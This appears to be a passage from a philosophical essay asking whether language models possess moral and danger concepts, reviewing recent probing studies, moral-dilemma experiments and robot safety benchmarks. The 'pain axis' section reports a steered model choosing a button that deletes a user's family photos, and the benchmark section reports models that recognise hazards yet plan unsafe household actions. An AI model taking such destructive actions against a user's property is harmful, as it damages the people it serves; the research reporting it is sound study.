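So these models have more than one crude signal, and they learned this structure from text alone. But a separation of 0.16 standard deviations is slight, and even a large one might reflect only the topic of a post. Posts about care probably mention suffering more often, and posts about authority probably mention bosses and police. Using social norms as a baseline resembles the moral/conventional distinction, but the test psychologists give children keeps the act the same and removes the rule. A direction that separates hitting from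 talking in class may only reflect whether an act is violent. It would be more informative to describe the same punch in a school that forbids punching and in one that allows it.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied three models with at most about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For each of six moral categories (the same five plus liberty), Reblitz-Richardson trained a simple classifier to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones, then compared the directions the classifiers used. The moral directions had an average similarity of about 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, compared with 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral concepts. The moral directions are therefore distinct but have something in common, which Reblitz-Richardson notes might be emotional charge rather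 than morality itself.

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty will form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this, but with only six categories the test couldn't have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The most consistent pair was care and sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups.

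The same study included 300 dilemmas that set one category against another, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's agony. These bear on Evans's generality constraint, because if a model has a reusable representation of care, part of it should appear in dilemmas about care. On average, about 12% of a dilemma's direction came from its two categories, compared with about 4% for categories that weren't involved, which is weak evidence of reuse. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the rest represents the moral conflict itself. It may also partly represent style, since the dilemmas are short stories and the other sentences are plain statements. Reblitz-Richardson found that such differences helped to separate the two sets.

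### Judgements that shift with the description

A system can have separate moral categories without using them sensibly. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models 302 dilemmas about whether to keep or break a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Sauter and Schirmer then rewrote the dilemmas to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the suffering vividly, or replace strangers with the reader's own family. They ran each version 60 times on each model, varying the form of the question and the order of the answers.

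In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models mostly favoured keeping the rule. The rewritten versions made nearly all of them more likely to favour breaking it, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted most when the victims were family (12 points), slightly less when the description was vivid (11 points), and least when it spelled out the benefits (8 points). On average, the models shifted most when the benefits were spelled out, less when the description was vivid, and least when the victims were family.

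A model could also resemble people in one respect but not another. GPT-4o-Mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas. OpenHermes, an older and smaller model, agreed on only 35%, but its shifts in response to vivid descriptions correlated with people's at 0.61. With 20 dilemmas at most, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, which makes many of the study's other correlations weak evidence.

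A system that had memorised verdicts about types of act wouldn't shift like this, but somebody who had mastered WRONG might not either. The rewritten versions kept the consequences the same, and a mention of terrified screams is hardly a new reason to kill the gang's leader. People presumably shift because the screams upset them. If nothing upsets a model, it most likely shifts because it has learned from text how vivid writing changes people's verdicts. It would then reproduce the effects of an emotion it doesn't have, including the mistakes, which looks more like tracking what people call wrong than what is wrong.

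### A direction for pain

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a direction in all 25 models they tested that distinguishes pain from related things such as fear, sadness and non-painful bodily sensation. For sentences in natural language, a random sentence about pain scored higher on this direction than a random comparison sentence at least 93% of the time. They counted grief, humiliation and repeated failure as pain, so their category is broader than the sensation that people with CIP lack.

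The most relevant test used sentences about people who are injured but feel no pain. In every model, these scored well below the sentences about pain, though above the other comparison sentences. So the models largely separate pain from injury, a distinction that a child with congenital insensitivity to pain also has to learn from what other people say.

In conversations, the direction responded when a user insulted the model or repeatedly rejected its work, but not when a user described their own suffering. Conversations about a user's physical pain, such as a migraine or a broken arm, scored lowest of the 21 kinds, below casual chat. A third-person concept of pain ought to apply to a user's migraine. However, the direction did distinguish third-person sentences about pain from comparison sentences, so these models can evidently identify other people's pain in some way. Tagliabue and colleagues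 suggest that the direction tracks pain as something happening to oneself, but concede that this test can't distinguish the model's own pain from that of whoever is about to speak.

They then tested whether the direction plays the role that pain plays in animals. They added it to the activations of three Qwen models while the models chose between two buttons. In 75% of trials with the direction added, one model picked a button that deleted the user's family photos over one that did nothing, compared with 13% for a random direction and 0% with nothing added. The button offered no relief, so the model wasn't pressing it to escape from pain. When another button did offer free relief, adding the direction made the model *less* likely to press it (56% against 86%), whereas pain makes an animal more likely to seek relief.

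When Tagliabue and colleagues asked the altered model which button was better and which was worse, it often named the harmful button in answer to both questions. The intervention had disrupted the model's classifications as well as its choices, so the results don't show that the model knew deleting the photos was bad and did it anyway, as a caricature of a psychopath would. These experiments show that language models represent pain in some detail, but they give little reason to think that the models are ever in pain, and they don't isolate understanding from action.

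All three studies of internal structure used openly available models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the most capable current systems.

### Recognising a hazard and avoiding it

People with CIP can injure themselves because they don't know about a danger, don't notice it or aren't deterred by it. Researchers who test robots and the models that control them have begun to distinguish between failures like these.

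*EMBGuard* (2026) separates the verdict from the reason. Given a picture and a proposed action, a system must decide whether the action is risky and, if it is, identify the type of risk and describe the hazard. A system might correctly judge that lighting a stove beside a curtain is risky but describe the hazard as a slippery floor. A test that scored only the verdict would mark that answer correct.

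*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) distinguishes knowing what is dangerous from noticing a danger. In some cases, general knowledge and the instruction are enough to show that an action is unsafe. In others, the instruction sounds harmless and the danger is visible only in the scene, as when a user asks a robot to turn on a switch that powers a soldering iron resting on a wooden desk. According to the paper, earlier safety tests for robots consist almost entirely of the first kind of case and differ little from text-only tests. A robot could therefore do well on them and still miss a danger like the soldering iron and start a fire.

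*CAPSafe* (2026), which covers household tasks, shows most clearly that models can recognize unsafe actions without reliably avoiding them. Strong models accurately detected unsafe actions when given a detailed description of the surroundings, but they still had trouble producing long plans that were both safe and successful, especially when the hazards were severe. Examples of safe plans consistently helped, while abstract safety guidelines helped only the proprietary models.

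This doesn't show that the models fail to understand DANGEROUS. A long plan can fail because the planner loses track of the pan, just as a good cook preparing four dishes may burn one. The result with guidelines is a little more worrying, because someone who understands why a hot pan is dangerous should be able to apply a general warning about heat without seeing it applied first. But people often fail to act on general warnings too. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could stop a system just before its plan goes wrong and ask whether the next step is safe. If it answers no, it had recognised the danger but failed to use that recognition in its plan.

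*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,092 tasks about single scenes with 540 about longer sequences. It also separates situations where a robot could recover by itself from those it should leave to a human. The distinction is a good addition, because understanding a danger includes having some idea of whether one can deal with it.

### Whether learning from text is deference

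Language models learned "wrong" and "dangerous" from human usage, but that doesn't mean they defer to us about what those words apply to. A child who learns "wrong" from her parents may later disagree with them about whether eating meat is wrong.

Burge's patient defers because he treats the doctor's correction as a reason to give up his belief. A model that retracts a claim when a user objects does something similar, but the patient wouldn't change his mind about arthritis just because a stranger told him to. If a model abandoned any claim under pressure from anybody, no particular group's usage would fix what its words meant. Peacocke's conditions, under which a blind man can believe that postboxes are red, also require a willingness to assert things sincerely, and it's disputed whether a language model asserts anything.

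A different view is that a model's dependence on human text can take the place of deference, even if the model isn't willing to defer. Its words would be about arthritis or wrongness because they derive from ours. Wikforss's objection to Williamson applies here, since having a concept doesn't seem to consist in a causal connection with a community. A parrot's "red" also derives from ours, but that doesn't give the parrot the concept. On Greenberg's responsibility view, a model would have WRONG if it were answerable to the standard for wrongness. We do correct models by that standard, but this doesn't show that they are answerable to it, since we also correct the spelling on road signs without thinking the signs have made a mistake.

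The model may also have learned the wrong concept. Predicting text rewards a model for working out what people *call* wrong, as Hare's amoralist does. It may still learn more than this, just as a child rewarded for avoiding the kettle may come to think that the kettle is dangerous. To test this, one could train a model only on text from a town where everybody approves of public floggings but condemns other kinds of cruelty. If the model criticised the floggings on the grounds the town gives for condemning other cruelty, it wouldn't merely be repeating the town's verdicts.

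McDowell doubted that an outsider could predict how people will apply an evaluative concept. The models seem to predict this quite well, but their training data includes a great deal of what insiders wrote about why they care.

### The conditions applied to current systems

Whether these systems have or have mastered a concept depends on which philosophical condition is applied, as the example of explanation shows. Yu and colleagues cite research in which people rated models' moral justifications and advice as at least as good as a professional ethicist's. They also cite evidence that models adapt their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. A model that did this might show the first two of Hills's abilities with any one listener and still have no settled view of why an act was wrong.

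Motivation is disputed for a different reason. Models trained as assistants usually avoid harmful options, and someone who defines desires by their function could say that these models want to avoid harm. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, grant that a system without sentience could have a sense of justice. But they doubt that today's systems have one, partly because a sense of justice has to be robust and stable over time. They expect developers would have to build it deliberately.

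| Condition | Evidence from current systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting new cases | Strong models detect unsafe household actions from rich descriptions; scenes that only reveal the hazard visually are a harder test | Largely met in text |
| Recombination | Models can use "dangerous" of almost anything; moral dilemmas share a little internal structure with their component categories | Met in output, unclear internally |
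| Inference | Models can go from "likely to injure" to "dangerous" and on to "keep away" | Met in output |
| Explanation | People rate the justifications highly, but these may vary with the listener | Disputed |
| Deference | Models depend on human usage, but it is unclear whose corrections they answer to | Disputed |
| Emotion | Models have internal representations of pain and fear, with no good evidence of feeling | Probably not met |
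| Motivation | Trained models usually avoid harmful options; long plans are often unsafe or unsuccessful | Disputed |

"Met in output" is a hedge, because the generality constraint and Peacocke's conditions concern thoughts, and someone who denies that language models think will say that the models meet neither. That objection isn't specific to evaluative concepts, since it applies equally to SUBTRACTION. If we allow that these systems have any concepts, there is a fairly good case that some of them have DANGEROUS and WRONG. The case that they have mastered these concepts is weaker, even if mastery doesn't require emotion, because there are doubts about their explanations.

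### Where the clinical comparisons fail

Even if psychopaths can classify acts correctly without guilt, and people with CIP can recognise danger without pain, it does not follow that a machine can do both without feeling anything, because each group lacks only some of the feelings that most people have. Psychopaths have interests and some emotions. A man who feels no pity still knows what it is like to lose something he wanted. People with CIP have fear, grief and a body that they would rather keep intact.

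A language model may have no feelings or interests, which would make it more like Deonna and Teroni's emotionless creature than like any patient. Training adjusts the model whether or not it is curious, so it can acquire much of our evaluative vocabulary without wanting to. Blaiklock's doubt that a creature without curiosity could learn our evaluative concepts therefore doesn't apply to it.

A prisoner may give the respectable answer because he wants to be released, while a model may give it because its developers trained it to or because the same question and answer appeared in its training text. Hearsay helped people with CIP most when they were judging verbal descriptions, which are also what a language model mostly works from. We should therefore learn more from a model's performance on scenes like the soldering iron than from another written list of hazards.

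DANGEROUS raises a further difficulty, because harm has to be bad for somebody. The woman at the stove can think that it is dangerous to her nephew and that it is dangerous to her. A robot without interests could have the first thought, if it can think at all. It could also predict that the stove would melt its gripper, but that would be bad for its owner, not for the robot. So the robot might fully understand what is dangerous to people without ever having been in danger itself.

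The difference could matter even if a machine classified correctly, understood what it was doing and acted well. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) imagines artificial agents that act for moral reasons but have no experiences. They would feel no emotions, and nobody could wrong them. She argues that we should still prefer a human for some decisions, especially those involving relationships and certain kinds of responsibility, though not because the human would judge better. A patient may want her doctor to feel sorry when an operation goes wrong, and a machine couldn't feel sorry even if it knew exactly when regret was appropriate.
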